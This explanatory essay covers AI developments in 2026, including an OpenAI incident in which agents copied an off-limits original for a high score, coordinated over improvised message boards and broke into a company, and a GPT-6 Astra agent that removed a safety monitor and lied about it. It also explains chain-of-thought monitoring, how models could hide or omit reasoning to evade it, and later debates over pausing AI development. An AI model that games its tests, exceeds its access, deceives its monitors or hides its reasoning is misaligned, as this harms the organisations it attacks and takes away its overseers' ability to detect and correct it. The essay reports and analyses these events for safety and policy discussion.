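The behaviour began before the test. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model, it found that agents had increasingly probed off-limits parts of their environment. In one case, OpenAI had asked an agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high score, which reinforced the behaviour. The most serious forms of unauthorised communication between agents also became more common during training.

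The hundredfold reduction is encouraging but preliminary, and it applies to safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. Companies run their most capable systems internally first, often without those safeguards. If AI research ever accelerates sharply, it will probably do so inside these companies. A lower rate of misconduct also helps less if one agent's discovery can spread to hundreds of others, and the main message board started with a single note.

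Anthropic, Google, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute have also reported related incidents during tests. Wijk and colleagues mention that other companies' agents have improvised message boards too.

OpenAI called the incident an outlier and, on the same day, a "warning shot" for itself and the world. Both descriptions can be true, because the combination of circumstances was unusual, but impossible tasks, careless configurations and missed alerts are each common in any large organisation. Nobody yet knows whether such agents would do worse things in other circumstances, because the terms of the outside investigation excluded that question.

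### Reading a model's reasoning

OpenAI's main method for noticing misbehaviour is chain-of-thought monitoring. A reasoning model writes out its thoughts before it acts, and a second AI model checks these thoughts and the actions for signs of cheating, deception or sabotage. The second model passes anything serious to people. Before July, OpenAI had applied this monitoring mainly to the coding agents its staff used, and much less to research runs such as ExploitGym.

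In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explains why the method can work. He published the essay on 6 September, the day OpenAI announced its automated research intern. Much of a reasoning model's ability depends on the thoughts it writes down. If developers reward the model only for its results, not for how its thoughts look, training gives it no direct reason to hide a bad intention in those thoughts.

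Suppose a model writes "I can't solve this, so I'll copy the answer" and then copies it. Penalising the copying may teach the model not to copy, but penalising the sentence may teach it to copy without writing the sentence, which would deprive the monitor of its best clue. OpenAI therefore tries not to train on the reasoning itself. It also hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users, mainly because displaying it would have put the company under pressure to make it presentable.

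The July incident provides some evidence for this approach. The agents wrote openly about cheating, and although they worked hard to falsify their commands and results, they made no apparent effort to falsify their thoughts. This was odd, because a scorer with the full transcript could have read their thoughts too. Wijk and colleagues suggest, without being sure, that the agents may have learned in training that nobody graded their thoughts.

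OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, given how much the agents wrote down. But OpenAI had improved these monitors to recognise the kinds of behaviour it found in the incident. A better test would be whether they can catch the next incident, which may look different.

They may also have less to read. Pachocki reports that OpenAI's evaluations show that it can rely on this kind of monitoring less and less, and he gives three reasons.

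Models now mix their private reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to train many of these messages, for example to be polite or accurate, and it is hard to do this without also affecting the reasoning around them.

Models are also getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. A model that has learned that its reasoning may be read could choose what to put in it.

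Finally, models are becoming able to do more of their reasoning without writing it down. A teacher can check the working of a pupil who multiplies 17 by 24 on paper, but not of one who does it in their head. As models improve in this way, they could plan more of their misconduct without leaving a written record.

The decline matters particularly for GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI still regards chain-of-thought monitoring as critical for studying models of Astra's class. The essay is good evidence that OpenAI's chief scientist is worried, but it doesn't give the size of the decline or describe the test conditions, so readers can't calculate from it how much misconduct a monitor would miss.

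Pachocki also describes Astra as significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. Better alignment doesn't necessarily make up for worse monitoring. Suppose an older model misbehaves in 20 of every 10,000 tasks and its monitor catches 95 percent of these cases, missing one. If a newer model misbehaves in only 10 of every 10,000 tasks but its monitor catches 80 percent, two go unnoticed. Developers who count only the failures they notice will also see the number fall from 19 to 8, which overstates the improvement.

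Pachocki hopes to make the written reasoning more informative again and to combine it with monitors that directly examine a model's internal activity. He considers the problems difficult but possibly solvable. Until they are solved, he expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress.

### "An Alien Mind"

The essay explains that OpenAI depends so much on monitoring because developers have no satisfactory theory of how a model will apply what it learned in training to new situations, so they have to train it and then see what it does. Pachocki thinks they are unlikely to find such a theory soon without help from more powerful AI.

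He distinguishes goal alignment from value alignment. Goal alignment means a system tries to achieve the goal someone has given it, which includes following instructions and working out what people want. Value alignment means it holds to general principles and acts reasonably when its instructions are unclear, its goals conflict or someone is trying to manipulate it. A delivery driver with goal alignment would try to bring a parcel to the right address on time. A driver with value alignment would also stop to help someone lying in the road, even if the instructions didn't mention it.

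Pachocki considers value alignment more important in the long run, because more capable systems will face more situations their developers didn't foresee. These systems would also need to keep their values when they believed nobody was watching.

The July incident shows how uneven a model's values can be. One agent had gained access to an email account and considered emailing the owner of a private dataset for permission to use it. It first asked the message board, where another agent vetoed the email because it would manipulate a real person. The first agent accepted the veto, and the group went on hacking. Pachocki sees this as a failure of generalisation, in which the agents kept the rule against manipulating people but did not apply the spirit of their other training to breaking into a company.

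Current methods for teaching values to AI models have known weaknesses. Developers often have another AI system compare a model's actions with written principles and reward the actions that follow them. This works well in ordinary cases but can fail in situations the training didn't cover. Developers can also give the model examples of good conduct early in its training, so that it starts from a well-behaved character. But later training on very hard goals may teach it to reinterpret its principles to suit the goal, much as a person under pressure at work can find reasons why a rule doesn't apply this time.

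Pachocki thinks defence is the best argument for OpenAI to keep training more capable models quickly, even if alignment is unreliable and monitoring is getting harder. Models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and agents will soon be able to get into all but the most secure infrastructure. Criminals will use some of these agents, and some may go beyond what even the criminals intended. He expects people to need powerful, aligned AI to secure important systems, stop rogue agents in real time and invent new protections. OpenAI also warned in August that other companies' models, including open ones, would soon be about as capable as its own.

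A lead would help defenders. If a developer's model can find a flaw six months before attackers' models can, defenders have six months to repair it. But the lead only helps if people make the repairs, and Pachocki writes of a narrow window for using the best models that already exist. His argument supports using today's models for security more clearly than it supports training much smarter ones. Defenders will need smarter models if attackers will get them anyway, but attackers may get them sooner if the leading companies develop the methods first.

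Defence would also require a great deal of trust in AI. A system that stops attacks in real time needs wide access to important computers and has to act faster than people can approve its decisions, so weak monitoring would be most dangerous in this kind of job. A hospital that gave such a system control of its network would have to be confident that the system wouldn't exceed its instructions as OpenAI's agents did.

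Pachocki doesn't think defence justifies racing ahead. He believes no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, and he favours slowdowns until there are shared safety limits. He also doubts that greatly accelerating AI research is the right choice for researchers as a whole. OpenAI still directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because he sees no other way for it to stay at the frontier.

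## The Riemann proof of November 2026 and the calls for shared limits

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Two days later, Meta's chief AI officer cited the proof to argue that people might soon lose control of AI, and OpenAI's chief scientist proposed limits that developers would agree not to cross.

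### What Lean checked

The Riemann zeta function extends the infinite sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … to complex values of s. The points where it equals zero determine how far the prime numbers deviate from a smooth average. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all these zeros, except those at −2, −4, −6 and so on, have a real part of ½.

An online database holds more than 103 billion of these zeros, all with real part ½, according to *The Riemann Hypothesis and Prime Numbers* (2026). But there are infinitely many, so computing more of them could never rule out an exception.

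According to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026), Alpöge worked with an internal version of Claude from 6 October to 16 November. He steered the research towards a promising approach, and Claude did more and more of the work. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Instead of a conventional paper, he published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. He had also generated a version in ordinary language, but it ran to over 250,000 pages and he chose not to release it.

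A Lean proof breaks an argument into tiny steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows logically from the ones before it. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains how this differs from one AI checking another's work. Claude is statistical and can make things up, whereas the kernel applies fixed rules literally. Programmers have also written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to occur in the others.

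The Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's main mathematical library, and the organisation that develops Lean certified the proof on 21 November. They used several independent checkers, two of which come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof.

People still had to check that Alpöge had proved the right statement, because the kernel would also accept a valid proof of a different one. This was easier because Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had already described a formal statement of the hypothesis for the library. The verifiers confirmed that Alpöge's proof used that statement, so he couldn't have written his own to suit the proof.

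On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Masullo announced a proof written without AI. Experts are fairly sceptical of it, according to ČT24's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy od AI je správný, věří matematik řešení „svatého grálu“*. Masullo's proof is more traditional, but mathematicians became confident much sooner in Alpöge's, which nobody could read.

Lean can establish that a theorem is true without helping anyone understand why. Even someone who follows every step of a proof may not see how the steps fit together. Alpöge admitted that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it.

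Mathematicians have been catching up quickly. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that on 25 November, Luke Sernau of Anthropic and his colleagues, again working with Claude, published a version of the proof with only 76,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo explained the basic argument in 15 steps. One central idea is to construct mathematical objects that must be divisible by very large numbers, which conflicts with a limit on their size. On 2 December, Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, posted a six-page account of the argument's core, according to MeteoWeb.

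Specialists can now follow the outline, though they still rely on computers for much of the detail. Two reconstructions in ordinary mathematical language run to 1,687 and 1,155 pages. AI helped to write both, and nobody has yet completed an independent review of either. Before awarding its $1 million prize for a solution, the Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

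The episode is encouraging for oversight, because a simple program checked the work of a system that had outpaced the mathematician directing it. But mathematics is an unusually favourable case. If a superintelligence proposed a new treaty or a redesign of the power grid, no such program could certify that the plan was good for people.

### From the proof to a loss of control

On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI work, called the proof the greatest intellectual achievement in history. He wrote that many physicists would consider the discovery of the atomic bomb "a homework problem" by comparison. He argued that because AI research is "much less intellectually demanding", models will soon be able to automate all of it and improve themselves. According to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he concluded that people would find it nearly impossible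 to control a system a thousand times smarter than they are.

Elon Musk went further the same day, writing, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity", Mint reported. "Singularity" commonly means a point after which people can no longer follow or predict machine-driven progress. A proof in one branch of mathematics can't show that a system is superintelligent in Bostrom's sense. Musk had written a day earlier that the proof's main use so far was to remove an "if" from theorems that had assumed the hypothesis.

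Wang ranks tasks by how hard people find them, which is a poor guide to what machines can do. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, more than a decade before computers could reliably tell cats from dogs in photographs. The proof is also a single success, and Alpöge helped by choosing the direction. To judge how reliable the model is, outsiders would need to know which problems it failed to solve.

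Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine learning researcher at New York University, objected that proving a conjecture differs from inventing a new framework. Riemann had stated the problem 167 years earlier, and a proof can be checked exactly. The inventors of the Transformer had no such statement to start from and could test their design only by training models with it.

This is a good objection to the claim that AI can already do all of AI research, but it doesn't rule out AI doing most of it. If Anthropic is right that most progress between breakthroughs comes from making systems larger and fixing what breaks, a company could automate much of its research without new frameworks. The distinction may also be less sharp than it sounds, because Rubinstein's account connects prime numbers with elliptic curves in a surprising way, and finding such a connection is closer to invention than to applying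 a known method.

Wang's own example suggests that automation could lag behind intelligence. He argued that models had surpassed the raw intellectual demands of everyday engineering and business by late 2024, when OpenAI's o3 model mastered a difficult school mathematics competition. They still lacked knowledge of particular fields, context and practical know-how. In his view, coding became easy for them after about two more years of work. A similar lag after the Riemann proof would put full automation of AI research around the end of 2028. Even then, the automated researchers would have to wait for experiments and training runs, which a mathematician doesn't need.

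Control could be in doubt long before a system is a thousand times smarter than people, and "a thousand times smarter" has no agreed meaning. OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in July although they were far from superintelligent. That escape supports Wang's conclusion better than his own argument does.

He called it "lazy" to assume that superintelligence must come and that the only task is to make it safe. In a later post, he said Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wanted all companies to use most of their computing power to serve customers rather than to pursue recursive self-improvement. Hindustan Times pointed out that Meta's best model ranked below those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta would therefore give up less than its rivals under such a rule, though that doesn't make the rule a bad idea.

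### Limits based on perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made his proposal in an essay called "Perplexity and Intelligence". Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Suppose a model had given probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three tokens that came next in a document. Multiplying the reciprocals gives 2 × 4 × 8 = 64, and the cube root of 64 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens.

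OpenAI measures the logarithm of this number on a sample of its internal code that it keeps out of training. Most of the figures below come from The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). Microsoft's figure comes from Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The last column gives the corresponding perplexities, assuming natural logarithms.

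| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.27 |
| OpenAI model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.14 |
| Range where Pachocki expects further major abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit and not to cross it until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a definite milestone. His example is a successor to the chain-of-thought monitors whose decline he described in "An Alien Mind". In October, OpenAI disclosed that a GPT-6 Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it.

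Pachocki fears that AI could produce many fundamental advances in pretraining, the main first stage of training, in quick succession as soon as 2027. He doubts that monitoring and alignment would keep up. But he attributes OpenAI's faster progress in 2026 mostly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and less to automation, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written in September that AI's growing ability to build its successors was the main cause of the industry's acceleration. If Pachocki is right, most of the effect of AI improving AI is still to come at OpenAI.

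Pachocki left open where the first limit should be and when it should take effect. The range of 0.68 to 0.70 in the table is his extrapolation from recent progress, not a proposed limit, and he doesn't know which abilities to expect in that range. He also didn't specify what would count as reaching the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

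Companies would also need a common way to measure perplexity. Suppose one model splits "takeoff" into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, while another treats it as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/4. Both predict the word equally well, but the first has a perplexity of 2 and the second 4. Microsoft could compare its model with OpenAI's only because both models used the same tokens and OpenAI let Microsoft use the same test data. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested measuring predictions per byte of text, which would remove the problem with tokens but not the need for shared data.

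More seriously, perplexity does not measure improvements made after pretraining, including the ability to reason at length. Zvi noticed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores even though they came out almost three years apart. A limit just beyond GPT-4's level would therefore have stopped little of OpenAI's progress over that period. Pachocki acknowledged this weakness, and it is one reason he wants to combine perplexity with other measurements.

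Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity score. A developer could stay within an agreed limit and still be surprised by what its model could do. Even so, perplexity has one advantage over a limit on computing power because it also reflects progress from better algorithms.

### Waiting periods and bans

Pachocki would limit how strong models become, while Amodei focuses on how quickly one model can help build the next. Amodei's September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", proposed three steps: independent evaluators inside each leading company, common safety standards and limits on speed among companies in democratic countries, and cooperation with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and OpenAI promised to do the same.

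He didn't expect governments to agree on everything at once. He thought a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest international agreement to reach, followed by testing before release. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder than either, as the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) explains.

On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay with principles for American law. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. Regulators would be able to block training or deployment if a model's safeguards don't match its abilities. He also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, as Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期* (2026) reports. A government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is testing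 a 14-day version, during which it uses each new frontier model for safety and security work but not to improve the next generation.

The effect of a waiting period depends on how long training takes. The table shows how many model generations a company could complete in a year if each generation had to help build the next.

| Length of a training run | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
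|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 9 days | 40.6 | 15.9 | 5.3 | 3.7 |

At today's training times, Anthropic's 14-day wait would make little difference. If AI researchers cut a training run to nine days, a 90-day wait would reduce the number of generations from about forty a year to fewer than four. A fixed wait therefore limits an intelligence explosion most when training is fast, which is also when people most need time to study each model. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

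But a waiting period wouldn't limit how much each generation improves. Older models could also continue the research during the wait, so a company would lose only the newest model's extra contribution.

A much stricter statement, organised by the Future of Life Institute in 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. More than 1,000 people signed, including Hinton, Bengio and Prince Harry, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who also signed, saw it as a demand for adequate safety measures, not a ban in the usual sense.

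The signatories would require public consent as well as technical progress. Pachocki's proposal would let developers go ahead once monitoring was good enough, whatever the public thought. The statement set no measurable threshold, so people could disagree about whether a company was developing superintelligence or a better assistant. Pachocki's number is easier to apply but may be a poor measure of danger.

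Amodei opposes stopping altogether, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. A few hours after his second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI could become. Developers would relax these limits as they grew more confident in their safety methods. Altman and Brockman warned that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if they couldn't understand it. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* points out that they proposed no body to enforce the limits.

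### The slowdowns of 2026 and the objections to them

Companies slowed some of their work during 2026. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Meta delayed its Muse model for months. In September, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after a series of security failures. In one, an agent in training got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI also abandoned the release of a successor to GPT-6 Astra after the model did worse on safety tests. As of 1 December, it was unclear whether the pause was still in force. Newer OpenAI models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, were in a public ranking by late November.

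Anthropic then postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay and the company would use the time to improve security and alignment. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers to safety and related work and is moving more than a hundred others, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller-scale research continues, so the company will make up part of the lost time.

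Amodei calls six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. His view is supported by METR's estimate that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it did a year earlier. At that pace, a company that gives up six weeks loses about as much progress as it would have lost in twelve weeks a year earlier.

Competition is the most obvious objection. Trump argued in September that a slowdown would endanger America's lead over China. Google has also kept up its pace, releasing four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). In response, Amodei proposes a law covering every leading American company, combined with negotiations abroad. He thinks that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage.

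Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that such a law would put too much trust in the regulator. He complained that Amodei had written at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could stop it. He also expects large companies to shape the rules in their own favour. These objections are a reason to limit the regulator's powers and require it to justify its decisions, but leaving matters to the companies would also concentrate power.

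From the other side, Zvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's strategy of setting a good example while staying at the frontier encourages others to race towards superintelligence. If Anthropic's safety standards are inadequate, rivals that copy both its speed and its standards will make the world more dangerous.

Outsiders also have little way to verify a delay. The Tech Trenches post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as safety work during the 14-day wait. Embedded evaluators could check both, provided they could publish their findings. For now, the Riemann proof is much easier to verify than the pause, because anyone with enough computing power can run it through a checker.

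Delaying AI would harm people if it also delayed AI's benefits. Amodei acknowledged in September that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits". If AI-driven medicine would save ten million lives a year, a three-month delay would mean 2.5 million more deaths. Judged only by the number of lives saved, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance that AI kills everyone by more than about 0.03 percentage points. That is a small reduction for someone who thinks the danger is near 10 percent, but a delay might not achieve even that if companies didn't use it to improve safety.

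Commercial interest is another reason for suspicion. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after a sale that raised about $81 billion, and Alpöge announced the proof the next day. He had found it late on 15 November and had asked Amodei whether he could announce it so close to the debut. The timing does not cast doubt on the proof, which independent checkers accepted. The timing is more relevant to Amodei's account of the training delay, which the prospectus of 26 October had already listed as a business risk.

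The shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of Amodei's second essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Some of the gain may have come from index funds, which had to buy the stock that day. Amodei also mentioned in the essay how quickly Claude was helping Anthropic replace outside software with its own, and shares in software companies such as Salesforce and Adobe fell.

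The share sale may make Anthropic less open for a while. Zvi wants it to publish perplexity figures as OpenAI did, but a legal quiet period after the sale restricts what it can disclose until 14 December. He also notes that, according to the prospectus, Amodei's call to pace the frontier doesn't describe Anthropic's own development or release schedule.

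## The singularity compared with religious apocalypse

Elon Musk greeted the Riemann proof with "Welcome to the Singularity". Years earlier, the novelist Ken MacLeod had mocked the idea of a singularity as "the rapture for nerds", after the moment when some Christians believe Jesus will carry the faithful up to heaven. The joke implies that people who expect a singularity have a religion without knowing it. Scholars of religion have made the comparison more carefully, and some critics treat it as a reason to take warnings about superintelligence less seriously.

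### Apocalyptic, millenarian and messianic belief

"Apocalypse" comes from the Greek for "revelation". The word opens the last book of the New Testament, in which an angel shows a man named John what "must soon take place". According to The Independent's *AI Apocalypse?*, God's promise of a new world in such writings encouraged ancient Jews and Christians in times of persecution. The word now usually means a catastrophe. The Critical Dictionary of Apocalyptic and Millenarian Movements (CDAMM) covers both senses, defining apocalypticism as belief in the impending or possible destruction of the world, or in the destruction or radical transformation of the existing social order.

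Millenarian belief is about a coming golden age. The name comes from Christ's thousand-year reign in the Book of Revelation. The historian Norman Cohn defined it as the expectation of salvation that is collective, earthly, imminent, total and miraculous. Later scholars broadened the definition to include heavenly salvation and secular movements. CenSAMM's *Millenarianism* (2021) describes several types. In catastrophic millennialism, the present order has to be destroyed before the golden age can begin. In progressive millennialism, people build the better world themselves. Avertive millennialism holds that people can prevent the catastrophe by responding in the right way.

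Messianic belief expects deliverance from one coming redeemer.

The apostle Paul held all three kinds of belief. In letters from around the 50s AD, he wrote that Jesus would soon return, that dead believers would rise, and that those still living would meet them in the air. At the last trumpet, everyone's body would be changed. Paul seems to have expected to be alive when this happened, according to CDAMM's *Pauline Apocalypticism and the Pastoral Epistles*. He died within a couple of decades, and Christians still expect Jesus to return.

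### How scholars connect AI with Christian hopes

In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the historian David Noble argued that Western enthusiasm for technology grew out of Christianity. From the Middle Ages on, some Christians hoped that the useful arts could restore the perfection Adam had lost. Noble traced this hope from medieval monasteries to space flight, genetic engineering and AI. A page from the Oxford Martin School gives an early example. Most Christians expected God to raise the dead, but a few thought people could do it through science. One of them, the thirteenth-century friar Roger Bacon, tried to develop an elixir to do so.

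The best-known comparison with AI is by Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion and technology, in his article *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), which he later expanded into a book of the same name (2010). He identified three main elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism. Believers feel alienated in the present world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect purified bodies to live in it. He found the same elements in popular science books about robotics and AI, in which people frustrated by bodily life look forward to copying their minds into machines and living forever in a virtual world.

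Geraci's main examples were the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. CDAMM's *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism* explains that Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs. The singularity ends the fifth, and in the sixth the universe becomes intelligent. In Geraci's view, such writers replace God in the story with laws of cosmic progress.

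The anthropologist Beth Singler studied people who hold such beliefs. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing. At a transhumanist conference in Britain with about 60 people, she heard speakers propose to end suffering by redesigning the human mind and body. The speakers also described the Earth as disposable because humanity's future was among the stars. On the forum LessWrong, by contrast, she found despair about a future in which machines dominate people. She interprets both the hope and the despair as expressions of anxiety.

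Greg Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, argues that religions developed ways of dealing with people's fears of death and of losing control, and that the technology industry keeps repeating these patterns without recognising them. He makes this argument in *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, an article adapted from his book *Tech Agnostic* (2024).

These scholars show convincingly that some hopes for AI come from religious ideas. But their evidence is mostly from popular books, conferences and online forums. A growth equation that economists also use for ordinary research has different origins, even if its results sometimes excite the same readers.

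### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

People who talk about superintelligence don't all expect the same thing, so the table compares early Christian belief with both Kurzweil's singularity and the warning in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

| Feature | Early Christian apocalypse | Kurzweil's singularity | Yudkowsky and Soares's warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imminent break | Christ returns soon | About 2045 | Follows if anyone builds a superintelligence |
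| Judgment | God separates the saved from the damned | None | None, since everyone dies |
| New bodies | The dead rise and the living are changed | People merge with machines | None |
| Immortality | Eternal life for the saved | Life extended by technology | None |
| An elect who know | Those who accept the revelation | Those who grasp exponential growth | Those who accept the argument, though it won't save them |
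| Cause | God | Technological progress | Developers, who could stop |

Kurzweil's account of the singularity matches religious apocalypse on most points of comparison. The main exception is judgment, because he doesn't expect the singularity to reward the good and punish the wicked. Vox's *Silicon Valley’s vision for AI?* draws a parallel between divine judgment and the hope that AI will judge with mathematical certainty which choice is best. But choosing the best option, such as a bus timetable, is different from judging people, as God does at the Last Judgment.

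A closer match is Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment that a user posted on the forum LessWrong. In it, a benevolent superintelligence wants to have existed sooner, because it could then have helped more people. To give people a reason to build it, it tortures anyone who knew it might exist and didn't help. The scenario thus has equivalents of a divine judge, a commandment and hell. Yudkowsky banned discussion of it on the site. Epstein treats it as the most influential example of belief in an AI god, but grants that many people who imagine such scenarios may not be serious. Many people likewise discuss trolley problems without expecting to face one.

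Yudkowsky and Soares's warning matches much less of the pattern. It has an imminent break and a small group who say they understand it, but no paradise and no survivors. It fits the avertive type best, because people can prevent the disaster by not building the machine. But a warning about an asteroid that people could deflect from the Earth would fit that type too. CDAMM's definition is so broad that calling a belief "apocalyptic" may mean little more than that it concerns a very large disaster.

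The comparison also fails because readers of an AI forecast can check the data, change an assumption and calculate a different date, while John's readers had to trust that an angel had spoken to him. Many readers don't check, though, and someone who accepts a forecast because a famous scientist believes it may be relying on authority much as John's readers did.

In *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Thelot (2026) asks who would be saved by a machine that offered immortality. The answer could be the few who can afford it. The question is a good one, but it isn't specific to AI, since it would also apply to an expensive cancer drug.

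### Believers and figures of speech

Some people accept the religious label. When a reporter asked Kurzweil whether AI was his religion, he eventually answered "Yes", according to The Independent. He said his expectations about technology influenced how he felt about being alive and what he chose to do.

Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who worked on self-driving cars at Google, went further and founded a church called Way of the Future. He filed its articles of incorporation in 2015, according to the University of Chicago Divinity School's *Deus ex Machina*. The church told the American tax authorities that it would promote the "worship of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". Levandowski told *Wired* in 2017 that this god wouldn't cause lightning or hurricanes, but that he didn't know what else to call something a billion times smarter than the smartest person. He closed the church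 in February 2021 and gave its remaining funds, more than $172,000, to the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation. In November 2023 he announced that he was reviving it with a "couple thousand people", Epstein reports.

Others combine the singularity with an older faith or start a new one. Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist, told Epstein that he considered the resurrection of the dead and the singularity "the same thing". The Church of AI wants to create an artificial being that would support, care for and control its community, according to taz's *Wenn Technologie zur Religion wird*.

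Most religious language about AI is looser. Sam Altman has called OpenAI's technology a "magic intelligence in the sky", and Hinton has called AI "godlike", but neither phrase implies that the speaker worships it. Other speakers use religious words as criticism. In The Independent's *How Silicon Valley is using religious language to talk about AI*, Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, compares the heads of the four big American AI companies to prophets, each with his own version of the Gospel. The investor Peter Thiel, however, is serious when he connects technology with the Antichrist.

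Tegmark also shows that people can fear AI without hoping it will create a heaven. He has campaigned for years against the uncontrolled development of powerful AI, but he considers the scientific case for ideas like Kurzweil's no stronger than the case for a religious afterlife.

Financial incentives make it harder to judge who is sincere. Geraci told The Independent that such fantasies made little money twenty years ago, whereas Altman now has a financial incentive to say that AGI is close. The German newspaper taz calls most predictions of doom mere marketing. Marketing may explain some of what companies say, but it explains little of what MIRI says, since MIRI wants governments to stop the industry altogether.

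### "It resembles a religion, so it is false"

Thelot finds six stages in end-time stories: a corrupted world, a prophecy, a time of suffering, a threat to everyone's survival, a rescue and a utopia. Warnings about AI follow the same stages, with researchers who solve the alignment problem as the rescuers. Thelot concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

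A prediction's resemblance to a religious apocalypse doesn't show that it is false. The history of the ozone layer fits most of the same stages. Industry released chemicals into the air, scientists warned in the 1970s that these could destroy the layer that protects life from ultraviolet light, and a hole appeared over Antarctica. Governments then agreed to phase the chemicals out, and the layer began to recover. The scientists were right, and it would have been a mistake to ignore them because their warning resembled religious prophecy.

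An idea's origin also doesn't determine whether it is true. H. G. Wells was an atheist, but he borrowed so heavily from Christian images of the end of the world that one scholar, quoted by CDAMM, compares him to a hellfire preacher. His 1914 novel described cities destroyed by "atomic bombs" three decades before anyone built one. Vox traces hopes for AI back to medieval theology, but says that an idea isn't wrong just because it is religious.

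The resemblance could still be weak evidence against the singularity. Suppose that 110 people have predicted a total change in human life and 10 of them are right. Of those 10, 6 sound apocalyptic, as do 80 of the 100 who are wrong. A prediction picked at random has a 9 percent chance of being right, and one that sounds apocalyptic has a 7 percent chance (6 in 86). The difference would be much larger if true predictions of enormous change rarely sounded apocalyptic, but it is hard to describe an enormous change without sounding that way.

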